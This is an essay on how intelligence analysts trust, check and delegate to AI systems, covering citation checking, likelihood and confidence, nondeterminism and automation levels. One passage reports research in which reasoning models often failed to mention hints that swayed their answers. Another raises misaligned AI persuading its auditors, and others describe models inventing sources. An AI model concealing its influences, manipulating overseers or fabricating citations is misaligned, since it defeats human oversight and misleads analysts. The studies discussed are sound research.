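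In one of these stories, a signals intelligence collector came close to the 85% strategy. The collector had learned that the system was good at pointing out signals worth a look but poor at classifying them, and used it only to find signals. In another, a junior watchstander on an aircraft carrier training off Virginia reported a dangerous aircraft that could not possibly have been there, and the ship nearly went to battle stations. The software labelled each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The watchstander didn't know about this setting and mistook the worst case for an identification.

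Nine or even thirty stories can't show how common any of this is. People also remember dramatic events better than the slow growth of a habit, and someone who has gradually developed automation bias has no incident to report. The interviews are good evidence of what professionals notice about their own trust, but weaker evidence of what causes it. They also predate the current language models.

Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the same 30 incidents to see how other people affected trust in the system. Most models of trust include only the user and the machine. Dorton found 27 instances in which someone's trust depended on how other people dealt with the system. In ten, it depended on whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the system, and in seven, on who had supplied or labelled its data. One participant lost trust after learning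 that the analysts who labelled the training data had to choose a label every time because they could not answer "I don't know".

Colleagues' use of the AI also mattered. Two participants lost trust because their co-workers depended on the AI and no longer knew the subject well enough to spot its errors. Another participant's office needed a month or longer to produce a careful answer. By then, people were already relying on the AI's quick answer, and the analysts had to ask them to tell their bosses it was wrong. An individual analyst's calibration would not have helped much there, because the AI's answer had already reached the people who used it.

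### Who follows an AI's advice

Unlike interviews, which rely on memory, experiments can record what people do. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Australia, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

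People who knew the least about AI switched their answers after getting its advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident about it.

The curve shows how much people relied on the AI, but not whether they should have, which depends on whether its advice was right. Some switches turned a wrong answer into a right one, and others did the reverse. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, improvements made up about half of these switches for people who knew little about AI and nearly 70% for those with the most background in it. However, participants averaged only 53% in practice, on a task where guessing would get 50%. Most had little evidence of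 their own to weigh against the AI's advice, whereas an experienced imagery analyst would have a good deal.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task in 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Counting only rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for practice scores and other differences, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

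Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would be strikingly high aversion, but the figure is probably too high. They say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they counted 1,592 rounds for the public, which is about how many there would be if they had included all the easier rounds with AI advice. If they did include them all, someone who was right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as rejecting good advice.

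Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the matched public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues see this as better calibration, and outside the laboratory it would be sensible. In the experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random under either label, so the result shows that cadets respond to information about testing, but not whether they trust AI more accurately. Their training may explain the difference, but they also scored 77% in practice, against the public's 52%, and took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common.

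None of this involved a language model, which gives its advice in prose and usually with reasons. In a small 2023 study reported by Dreslin and Baweja, laboratory staff read a language model's answers to 20 questions, and eight of them left comments. All of them spotted the one answer the researchers had deliberately falsified. They were less sure about answers outside their own knowledge, such as the chemistry of Jupiter, and one wondered how a person who saw a single "near correct" answer would know to be suspicious. Deferring to a language model can still work better than using it only to check one's own guesses, as it did in Ming's forecasting pilot.

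### Persuasive prose

Language models can also change people's minds, so good prose might win them more trust than their accuracy deserves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, mostly about British policy. The AI moved people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved it by 8.3 points.

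The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less.

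True and false claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 76,977 participants, in which the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

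So a dense and fluent text can seem stronger and more informative without being more accurate. The experiments don't show that such text would raise an analyst's trust in an AI. They measured opinions about policy, and a person can change an opinion without trusting the AI more. The AI also had instructions to persuade, which an agency would be unlikely to give its drafting software. The participants were members of the public, who had no duty to check the AI's claims and no files to check them against.

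Expertise may protect analysts, but probably not completely. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. Wordy answers may also backfire. The laboratory staff in Dreslin and Baweja's study complained of superfluous information in the model's answers, and one found its clunky language suspicious. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the follow-up five to ten months later. This fading offers an agency little protection, because a bad draft can do harm even if the analyst believes it only until the assessment goes out.

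If persuasive prose raises trust, it will probably do so on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, and so won't help analysts judge when to rely on the AI. In the example above, an analyst persuaded to accept everything drops from 85% to 80% in the quiet period and from 75% to 60% in the crisis. Agencies could test for this fairly cheaply by giving analysts the same AI judgements, some right and some wrong, in a bare version and a polished one, and counting how many of the wrong ones the analysts accept in each.

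### Whether "trust" is the right word

Some researchers doubt that anyone can trust a machine in the proper sense. In *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, a paper from Australia's national science agency, McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to an influential account of trust between people. On that account, people are trustworthy if they have ability, integrity and benevolence, meaning that they are good at the job, keep to acceptable principles and wish the other person well. A translation program can be good at its job, but it has no principles or goodwill. If trust requires benevolence, and benevolence requires intentions, then analysts can depend on software, as they do on a lift, but cannot trust it.

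Lee and See had already addressed this by replacing the three human qualities with performance, process and purpose. Performance is how reliably the system does the task. Process is whether the way it works suits the situation and the user's goals. Purpose is what the designers intended the system to do, so the relevant intentions are the designers'.

The reply works well for intelligence, where people have good reason to care who made a tool. Suppose a translation program beats every rival in tests but comes from a company under the influence of a hostile government. An analyst might accept the test results and still refuse to use the program on secret files, because she worries about its makers and that it might one day leave out a sentence. That worry is different from a judgement about the program's reliability.

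The reply is less complete for AI agents, which choose their own steps and may pursue something that neither the designer nor the user intended. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems with misaligned objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit them. The designers' good intentions would then be a poor guide to the system's behaviour, whether or not one says the system has intentions of its own.

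Dorton suggests that "fitness" may describe some of the interview findings better than "trust". An analyst who rates a system lower because inexperienced people labelled its data may simply have learned that it performs badly. That is fair for those cases, but fitness is another name for trustworthiness on a task, and it can't replace trust. The analyst with the deadline has an attitude to her translation program that may be wrong, and we need a word for that attitude as well as for the program's quality. "Trust" is suitable, provided that nobody infers from it that the machine owes the analyst loyalty.

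### How trust passes from one agency to another

Analysts often receive the output of an AI system they have never used, because another agency runs it. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish trust, which grows out of familiarity and shared experience, from confidence, which is faith in the programmers, testers and procedures behind a system. A State Department analyst who gets a vehicle count from another agency's software has no experience with that software, but she can have confidence in the agency's testing or trust the people who sent the count.

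Trust in people carries over to their tools. One of Dorton and Harper's participants joined a team that already used a system, and trusted the system a little before using it because they trusted the team. This also makes trust fragile across organisations, where people know less about each other's habits. Another participant's view of a system depended on "how other units do this process", particularly whether those units did any quality control.

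Agencies can share test results more easily than personal trust, but one agency's results can mislead another. Suppose an AI answers 90% of familiar questions correctly and 50% of unfamiliar ones. The first agency tests it on its own work, where three quarters of the questions are familiar, and reports 80% accuracy. The same system is right only 60% of the time at a second agency, where a quarter of the questions are familiar. Offices may also differ in how they use the output. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* reports an Alan Turing Institute study which found that how analysts handle a system's output is highly specific to their context. Some readers may also ignore test results. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with little trust in AI generally paid less attention to whether a particular system had finished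 its testing.

Agreement between agencies can build trust faster than it should. In four of the incidents Dorton studied, trust changed after people who weren't using the AI confirmed or disputed its output, as when another intelligence cell confirmed that a threat was in the area. Such confirmation is a good reason for trust if the other cell has its own sources. If it has read the same intercepted call, or run the same model over it, its agreement adds no independent evidence. The analyst could tell the difference from a record of where each judgement came from, but secrecy rules may prevent her from seeing it.

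Distrust of a system also spreads to people. After the false alarm on the carrier, the officer in charge lost trust in the watchstander, the supervisor and their entire section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to regain it. The false alarm came from a software setting that nobody had explained to the watchstander. Similarly, if an agency passes on an AI's mistake under its own name, readers could discount its human sources and linguists as well.

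There is little direct research on trust across organisations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that American defence research had focused more on building trust into the technology than on studying the people who use it. It also called for more joint work with allies. Agencies could make a modest improvement by sharing more detailed accuracy figures. American agencies already have to enter their AI models in a shared registry, and an entry would be more useful to analysts elsewhere if it gave accuracy for each kind of question instead of a single average.

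## What analysts need to see to check an AI's work

An accuracy figure shows how often an AI is right on a certain kind of question, but not whether a particular paragraph is right. Suppose the AI in the border case writes, "The country will probably invade within a month, because it has moved fuel to the front." The analyst needs to know which reports mention the fuel, why moving it points to an invasion rather than an exercise, what probability "probably" stands for, and how solid the basis for that estimate is. Her readers may also need to know that an AI wrote the sentence.

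Transparency covers four separate things: the sources behind an output, the reasoning, the stated uncertainty and the record of what the AI contributed. A system can do well on one and badly on another. For example, its reasoning may be clear but based on a report that doesn't exist.

### What the American standards require

The main American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which sets nine tradecraft standards for analytic products. Several of them bear on these four things:

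| What the analyst needs to see | What Directive 203 requires of a product |
|---|---|
| Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods |
| Reasoning | Separate information from assumptions and judgments, assess alternatives, argue clearly and logically |
| Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of an event and the confidence in the basis for it, and explain what causes the uncertainty |
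| The AI's contribution | Nothing specific, though "methodologies" could include the use of AI |

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government analyst then at Harvard's Belfer Center, sets out how a generative AI tool could meet two of the standards, which cover separating information from judgments and considering alternatives. In his example, a surveillance report describes a suspected spy driving through stop lights, going the wrong way down a one-way street and pulling over. The tool should list those facts, quote the report exactly and link to it. If it adds that the suspect was trying to shake off surveillance, it should label this as an interpretation and cite a source that describes such behaviour. It should also explain why it ranks each alternative explanation lower, and revise its findings if a later report shows that someone else was driving.

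McMahon listed these as requirements but did not report testing them. Current models routinely keep to such a format throughout a long report, which could reasonably be doubted in 2024, and they produce plausible alternatives on request. It remains doubtful whether the labels are right. Software can check a quotation by searching the report for the exact words, but it can't easily check that the assumption a model lists is the one its judgement depends on.

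McMahon also proposed adding a passage to Directive 203 that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and be able to explain their evidence, reasoning and confidence. The 2015 text and its later amendments, on ombudsmen and training, do not mention AI.

### Citations that don't support the sentence

A companion rule, Directive 206 (ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), requires analysts to cite a source wherever a specific judgement depends on it. They should choose the most original suitable source. If a reader who opens the source would not see why it is relevant, the text must explain why.

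AI tools often fall short of this because of how they find and cite sources. Typically, software searches the files for passages that resemble the question and gives them to a model, which writes an answer with references. These passages are on the right subject but may not prove the point. The model generates both the sentence and its reference as text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reference supports the sentence.

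Suppose Report 14 describes trucks at a fuel depot and adds that the source did not know where they were going. The AI writes that fuel is moving to the border and cites Report 14. The report exists and is about fuel, but it doesn't support the AI's sentence. The AI may also have combined it with Report 20, which is about a road closure near the border, and cited only Report 14.

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force research question, warns that a model may invent sources. Software can check for this by looking up every report number in the files. Sentences that their sources don't support are harder to find, because a person or another model has to read both the sentence and the source.

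In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union tested AI assistants on questions about the news. The assistants misrepresented the content in 45% of cases, according to Voronoi, a data graphics site. The union's own report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. These were consumer assistants searching the open web, so a newer model with a fixed set of files would probably do better. But even if only 3% of citations were bad, an assessment with 40 citations would have about a 70% chance of containing at least one bad citation.

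Since December 2024 the American agencies have also had a standard for citing open-source material, ICS 206-01. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public, according to Federal News Network, and is the first to cover AI. Pangea Research, a site for open-source researchers, explains that analysts must cite an AI tool much as they would a human source, with enough detail for readers to judge it, including the prompt and the model's version, settings, training data and known accuracy. If a data company has repackaged someone else's material, analysts should state who created the original, where it is hosted and what the company changed.

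The standard's example description of a generative AI source, which Mason quotes in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, names the platform and gives the prompt. The prompt asks for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. Readers can't tell from this description whether the platform supplied real National Geographic articles, or whether the articles support the report.

Treating the AI as a source suits some uses better than others. When software counts vehicles in a commercial satellite photograph, the count is new information, and readers need the software's error rate. When a model summarises three newspaper articles, the evidence is in the articles, so under Directive 206 the analyst should cite them, not just the model.

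### Telling readers that an AI was involved

ODNI's Directive 505 requires agencies to tell recipients, for example through a watermark, when AI "produced or substantially influenced" the intelligence data they receive. Agencies may omit the notice if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. Systems must also keep inputs and outputs traceable to each other as far as practicable.

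The directive doesn't define "substantially influenced". A machine-translated transcript clearly needs the label and an assessment in which software corrected the commas clearly doesn't, but triage is harder to judge. If an AI picks 200 intercepts out of two million and an analyst writes every word of the assessment herself, the AI's selection still determined what evidence she saw. That seems substantial, but if everything that began with AI triage were labelled, the label would soon be on nearly everything and readers would stop noticing it. McMahon points out that the analyst may not even know an AI processed the material before it reached her.

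For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed British analysts and other officials on behalf of CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre. Participants generally thought that a finished assessment need only mention that AI had been used, because the analyst had already taken its limits into account. Some also worried that describing a tool in detail might make decision-makers give it too much weight.

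This is reasonable for a minister but less so for an analyst in another agency who wants to build on the assessment. She needs to know which sentences came from the AI and which model wrote them, so that she doesn't mistake agreement from the same model for independent confirmation.

### Explanations that are not records

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and any of them can produce an explanation afterwards. Such an explanation may be well argued but still not accurately describe how the model produced the answer. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners for The Cipher Brief, gives this as the reason for leaving judgement to human analysts, but offers no data.

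Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are well behind current ones, so the rates may have changed.

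A model calculates each word from all the text in its context, including text that its written reasoning never mentions. Suppose an analyst mentions in her request that her branch chief thinks an invasion is unlikely, and the AI answers "unlikely" and gives three sensible reasons about logistics. If the remark about the chief swayed the answer, the explanation may not show it. The analyst can check by deleting the remark and asking again, preferably several times.

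For much of an analyst's work, a good argument for the AI's conclusion is enough. Directive 203 requires evidence and coherent reasoning to support a judgement, whatever first suggested it, and human analysts also misremember how they reached their conclusions. But McMahon wants agencies to adopt a stricter principle from NIST, the American standards institute, under which a system's explanation must correctly reflect how it produced the output. The models in the 2025 experiment would not have met that requirement.

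### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and normally picks among them partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Engineers can make it always pick the most probable word, but the answers may still vary because computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and the answers then diverge.

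In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with this supposedly fixed setting. They got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the researchers changed the software, all 1,000 responses were identical, but generating them took longer.

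That difference is harmless, but a switch from "likely" to "roughly even chance" would matter, and Directive 203 requires analysts to explain any change in a major judgement. If the AI's draft changes overnight with no new reports, analysts may have no explanation to give except chance.

McMahon wanted analysts to be able to recreate a tool's findings from its citations. They can go back to the sources, but the tool may not produce the same text again. Agencies therefore need to save the output, along with the prompt, the model's version and the passages it was given. Directive 206 already requires them to keep a record of changeable or fleeting sources, such as chat transcripts, for at least a year.

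Variation can also be useful. The Google DeepMind fact-checking study used disagreement among the AI's repeated ratings to help decide what people should check.

### How often models guess

Ideally an AI would say when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that models may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining, out of those it did not answer correctly.

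The rates differ widely between models. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the company reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

This doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong 59% of the time, because the rate leaves out every question it gets right. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate. Here are two invented models:

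| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% accuracy, 59% hallucination rate | 65% | 21% | 14% | 24% |
| 50% accuracy, 4% hallucination rate | 50% | 2% | 48% | 4% |

An analyst who can check every answer might prefer the model that guesses more, because it also gives more right answers. If she can't check them all, she is probably better off with the one that guesses less. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model is good. In an earlier set of the company's results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, at 67%.

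The test measures how well models answer from memory, whereas an analyst's tool usually has access to the reports. The rates therefore don't show how many sentences in a summary are false. They are probably a better guide to what a model does when the files don't contain the answer.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, and confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is. Someone who has examined a coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst might also put the chance of an invasion at 50%, but with low confidence, because she has only one doubtful report. Another report could easily move her estimate to 20% or 80%.

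Under Directive 203, analysts express likelihood in fixed terms, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). They must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) also separates likelihood from confidence. British analysts choose likelihood terms from a Probability Yardstick and rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is.

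A summary can easily lose the difference between how likely an event is and how confident analysts are in that judgment. Suppose an assessment reads, "An invasion is likely. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source." An AI summarising this in one line might write that analysts "have low confidence that the country will invade", which many readers would take to mean that an invasion is unlikely. Or it might drop the second sentence and report only that an invasion is likely.

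An AI can change the meaning of an estimate even when it copies the analyst's exact word. "Unlikely" covers 20–45% on the American scale but about 25–35% on the British one, where 40% to just under 50% is a "realistic possibility". If an American analyst means 42% and an AI copies her "unlikely" into a British summary, British readers will take it to mean about 25–35%.

AI also adds numbers, such as error rates, that measure neither likelihood nor confidence. Suppose software catches 90% of the fake accounts in an election campaign and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones, and one account in ten is fake. Out of 1,000 accounts, it flags 90 fake and 90 genuine, so a flagged account is 50% likely to be fake. If the error rates come from tests in another country, the analyst should have less confidence in that 50%.

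Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying such numbers in stages. The analyst first reduces error rates and details of the training data to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency. She then combines these into a single "statistical confidence" rating, which helps her choose both the Yardstick term and the confidence statement.

A single rating that feeds both the likelihood and confidence scales would spare a busy minister a lot of detail, but it could blur the distinction between them. In the example of the fake accounts, the error rates should affect the likelihood, while doubts about the tests should affect the confidence. Readers also can't tell from the rating why the software received it, because software that is excellent at home but untested abroad might get the same rating as software that is mediocre everywhere.

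Hughes and colleagues partly address this by recommending layers of information, with plain text for everyone and technical details for those who ask. They watched 16 senior British officials deal with an imaginary threat to an election, using made-up output from an AI classifier. The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they would other intelligence, and they believed it more readily about what had happened than about why. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, and one official without it said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." This was a single exercise, and the officials knew researchers were watching.

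Analysts may soon get uncertainty estimates directly from AI systems. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, proposes research on how to help them use these estimates but does not present results.

### When the AI shapes the question

All of these checks start after the AI has produced something. In June 2026 a researcher at America's National Intelligence University argued that generative AI influences analysts earlier, by shaping how they frame the question. On her account, older tools mostly changed the information analysts worked from, while a language model also suggests hypotheses and builds the story that connects the evidence each time an analyst returns to it. She worries that analysts will drift towards mainstream interpretations, and that junior ones will miss the discussions with mentors that teach them to think.

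In the border case, the analyst asks an AI why the troops have moved, and it suggests an invasion, an exercise or a bluff. She finds good sources on each, reasons carefully, states her uncertainty and labels the AI's contribution. But neither she nor the AI has considered whether the president sent the troops to the border because he feared a coup and wanted them away from the capital.

The argument draws on theories of cognition, not experiments with analysts, so it shows how this could happen but not how often it does. A manager or an old assessment can also narrow an analyst's thinking by framing the question, and Directive 203 already warns about the influence of existing positions. An analyst working alone might have missed the coup too. AI can instead widen the list of possibilities, and participants in the CETaS interviews suggested using it to challenge assessments and offer other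 viewpoints.

What is new is how far one bad framing could spread. A manager affects one office, but a popular model could affect every agency that uses it. Switching between models may help only partly, because models tend to share each other's errors. (The argument doesn't depend on the researcher's further claim that AI can't think. She supports it partly with what a language model answers when someone asks, and a model's account of itself is weak evidence.)

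She recommends that analysts mark what the AI contributed and describe the prompts. She also says agencies should insist on dissent, devil's advocates and structured techniques, use several models alongside human judgement, train analysts in AI's limitations, keep logs and review mistakes. She doesn't estimate how long these steps would take, but some clearly take longer than others. Software can log prompts and drafts without taking up the analyst's time. A second model may answer within a minute, but somebody has to compare the answers. Playing devil's advocate could take a colleague hours, and there may not be time for that in a crisis.

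Checking citations may take the most time, and Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI output by hand could use up the time the AI saves. At three minutes each, 40 citations take two hours. Checking ten at random takes half an hour, but if four of the 40 are bad, the sample will miss all four about 30% of the time. Analysts would do better to check every citation behind the key judgments and sample the rest.

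Even perfect citations wouldn't show an analyst that the AI had left out the possibility of a coup. She has a better chance of thinking of it if she spends ten minutes writing down her own explanations before she opens the AI. If she keeps the list, her agency can later compare it with the finished assessment to see whether the AI added possibilities or led her to drop some.

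## How much analysts can delegate to AI

When an analyst asks an AI for a draft, she delegates a task and some authority over how to do it, but remains answerable for the result. She can delegate a lot of work without giving the AI much autonomy (freedom to act without a person's approval). For example, she can have it write a whole assessment but stop for her approval after every paragraph.

A system can also have autonomy that the analyst never gave it. The triage software on her network may discard most intercepts before she logs in. A manager or an engineer delegated that choice, perhaps years ago, and may since have left. She also can't delegate authority that she lacks. If she isn't allowed to release an assessment, she can't authorise an AI agent to release one, although a badly configured network might let the agent do so.

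*ai and expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. Policymakers can't sit in on another government's deliberations or watch its missile sites, so they rely on an intelligence service to collect the information and interpret it. An analyst who uses an AI is therefore passing on part of a task that someone else delegated to her. A national security adviser who asks about troops at a border may not know that an AI did part of the work.

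### Four stages of a task

The question of whether to automate analysis needs to be broken into parts. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic.

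Sheridan and Verplank had earlier devised a well-known ten-level scale for automating decisions. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without consulting or informing the person.

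The border case might look like this, though agencies don't publish their actual settings:

| Stage | Task | Plausible level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Picking 200 intercepts out of two million | High: nobody sees the rest |
| Analysing it | Translating a call, counting tanks in a photograph | High, but a specialist can redo any item |
| Deciding | Choosing between "likely" and "unlikely" | Low to middle: the AI suggests, the analyst chooses |
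| Carrying out | Sending the assessment to the White House | Low: a person releases it |

Some tasks are hard to assign to a single stage or level. If software drafts a key judgment that an invasion is "likely", it is choosing one conclusion from several as well as writing up the analysis, which is level 4. If it will send the same draft in ten minutes unless the analyst objects, that is level 6. Triage belongs to the first stage but includes deciding what isn't worth reading. The stage also depends on whose task it is. The analyst's judgement is her decision, but the finished assessment is information for the adviser, and the decision comes later.

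Parasuraman and his co-authors recommend judging automation first by its effects on people: their mental workload, their awareness of the situation, their complacency and their skills. They then consider its reliability and the harm a bad outcome would do. Machine translation and automatic triage both reduce the analyst's workload, but triage also leaves her knowing less about what is in the traffic, and she may not notice.

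More automation doesn't always mean less human control, though the ten levels can give that impression. Software that reads two million intercepts might also let the analyst see a sample of what it dropped, change the criteria and run the search again. She would then have more control than if fifty junior colleagues had read them, because she could not realistically ask them to start over.

### Reports that machines write

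American agencies have wanted machine-written reports for some time. In about 2018, ODNI sponsored a public contest to see how well an algorithm could imitate analysts' reports. ODNI called the results "highly encouraging", but according to Breaking Defense the best entry looked good and didn't make much sense. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, accepted that analysts might hand routine updates and summaries to generative AI if people stayed involved, but urged caution about going faster.

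The CIA produced its first machine-written report the following year, deputy director Ellis announced in a speech on 9 April 2026. Defense One says only that the agency used AI to generate the report, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that the AI wrote it without human involvement.

The two versions may describe the same event, because "without human involvement" could mean several things. Perhaps software wrote all the text, but an analyst chose the subject and an editor approved the result. Or perhaps the software also chose the subject and sent the report out, which would be full automation at all four stages. "Intelligence report" is vague too. It could mean a raw report, such as a summary of a foreign broadcast, or a finished assessment of what a government will do next. A program that summarises broadcasts well may be of little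 use for writing assessments.

The CIA has not disclosed the AI-written report's subject or length, which model wrote it, who read it, or whether it contained mistakes. It is no longer surprising that an AI can write a competent report, but that doesn't show this one was as good as an analyst's. The agency could test this, and may already have done so in secret, by giving experienced reviewers unlabelled reports by analysts and by the AI on the same questions, then counting the errors in each.

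The CIA's plans are more ambitious than the one report. Ellis expects the AI "coworkers" within a couple of years, and he expects the agency to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" by the time officers run teams of AI agents, though he said humans would make the key decisions. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that his superior, director John Ratcliffe, said there is no risk-free approach to new technology and that the agency has to "move fast". Correcting course is a sensible policy for translation, where mistakes come to light quickly, but it is a weaker safeguard for judgements about a foreign leader's intentions.

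The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite pictures, also issues machine-made products. The reason is an expected shortage of analysts. One of its directors warned that intelligence organisations could soon need more than 8 million imagery analysts, which Deloitte says is over five times the number of people with top secret clearances. The public knows little else about the products and doesn't know how often they are wrong. NGA can find this out more easily than the CIA can, because anyone who doubts a count of vehicles can check it against the photograph.

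### The case for delegating more

*Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) makes the most sweeping public proposal. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer and the other two work on strategy in the agency's digital directorate, but the essay gives their own views. They argue that the traditional sequence of collection, processing, analysis and dissemination is too slow for the amount of data and the speed of events. They propose that a network of human-AI teams collect, analyse and disseminate intelligence at the same time.

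They expect to reach this point in three phases. At first, AI automates repetitive work and officers check its output. Then it becomes a collaborator that draws on many kinds of data while officers guide the hypotheses. In the last phase, it monitors world events, develops strategies and "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities to influence adversarial behavior", while people concentrate on oversight, ethics, leadership and final decisions. The teams direct themselves and may act within their mission without referring decisions to superiors.

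The proposal is most convincing about delay. A faster model won't shorten the days a draft spends in coordination, but letting teams decide for themselves might. However, Grunspan and colleagues present no trial of such a team and no error rates. They also say their ideas depend on substantial advances in AI, but models have improved a lot in the year since, so that caveat now matters less than the lack of a trial.

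The last phase, in which the AI exploits opportunities autonomously, is hard to reconcile with human control. Suppose an opportunity to influence a foreign general lasts for ten minutes. If an officer has to approve the action, the AI is not acting autonomously, but if the AI acts first, the officer's decision is not final. The best solution is for people to decide in advance which kinds of opportunity the AI may act on, which would give them real control, but only over situations they had foreseen.

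Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, thinks an AI system for shaping what adversaries do would blur analysis with advocacy. American analysts are supposed to inform decisions, not recommend policy, and Directive 203 requires their work to be independent of political considerations. Russo does not object to AI that tests assumptions or improves sourcing.

This objection is to combining two jobs, and it would apply even without AI. The CIA already runs covert operations and produces analysis. The danger is that a single team would plan an intervention and then assess whether it had worked. Delegating both jobs to the same model makes this worse, because the assessment could repeat any mistake in the plan.

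Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, also wants radical change. His article *Software-Defined Intelligence* sets out six forms of what he calls "software-defined intelligence", along with investments and policy changes to bring them about. He argues that the people who use intelligence expect more as generative AI improves, and warns that the agencies could become obsolete before they realise it.

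An adviser who has to wait three days for an assessment may put her question to a commercial model instead. The agency has two advantages over that model, its secret sources and its checks, and it would lose one of them if it dropped the checks to answer as quickly. This risk is a reason to delegate work that slows assessments without improving them, such as formatting or searching for earlier reports, but it doesn't show that analysts should delegate judgement.

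An opinion article in The Cipher Brief proposes changing what analysts deliver. It points out that a finished document leaves out the alternatives the analyst considered and the biases she weighed in her sources. With AI, she could record each step and deliver a searchable log that others could audit. Such logs would make delegated work easier to inspect, but only if somebody had time to read them. Another article in The Cipher Brief argues that agencies are limited by how much people can prioritise, interpret and act on in time.

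### The case for limits

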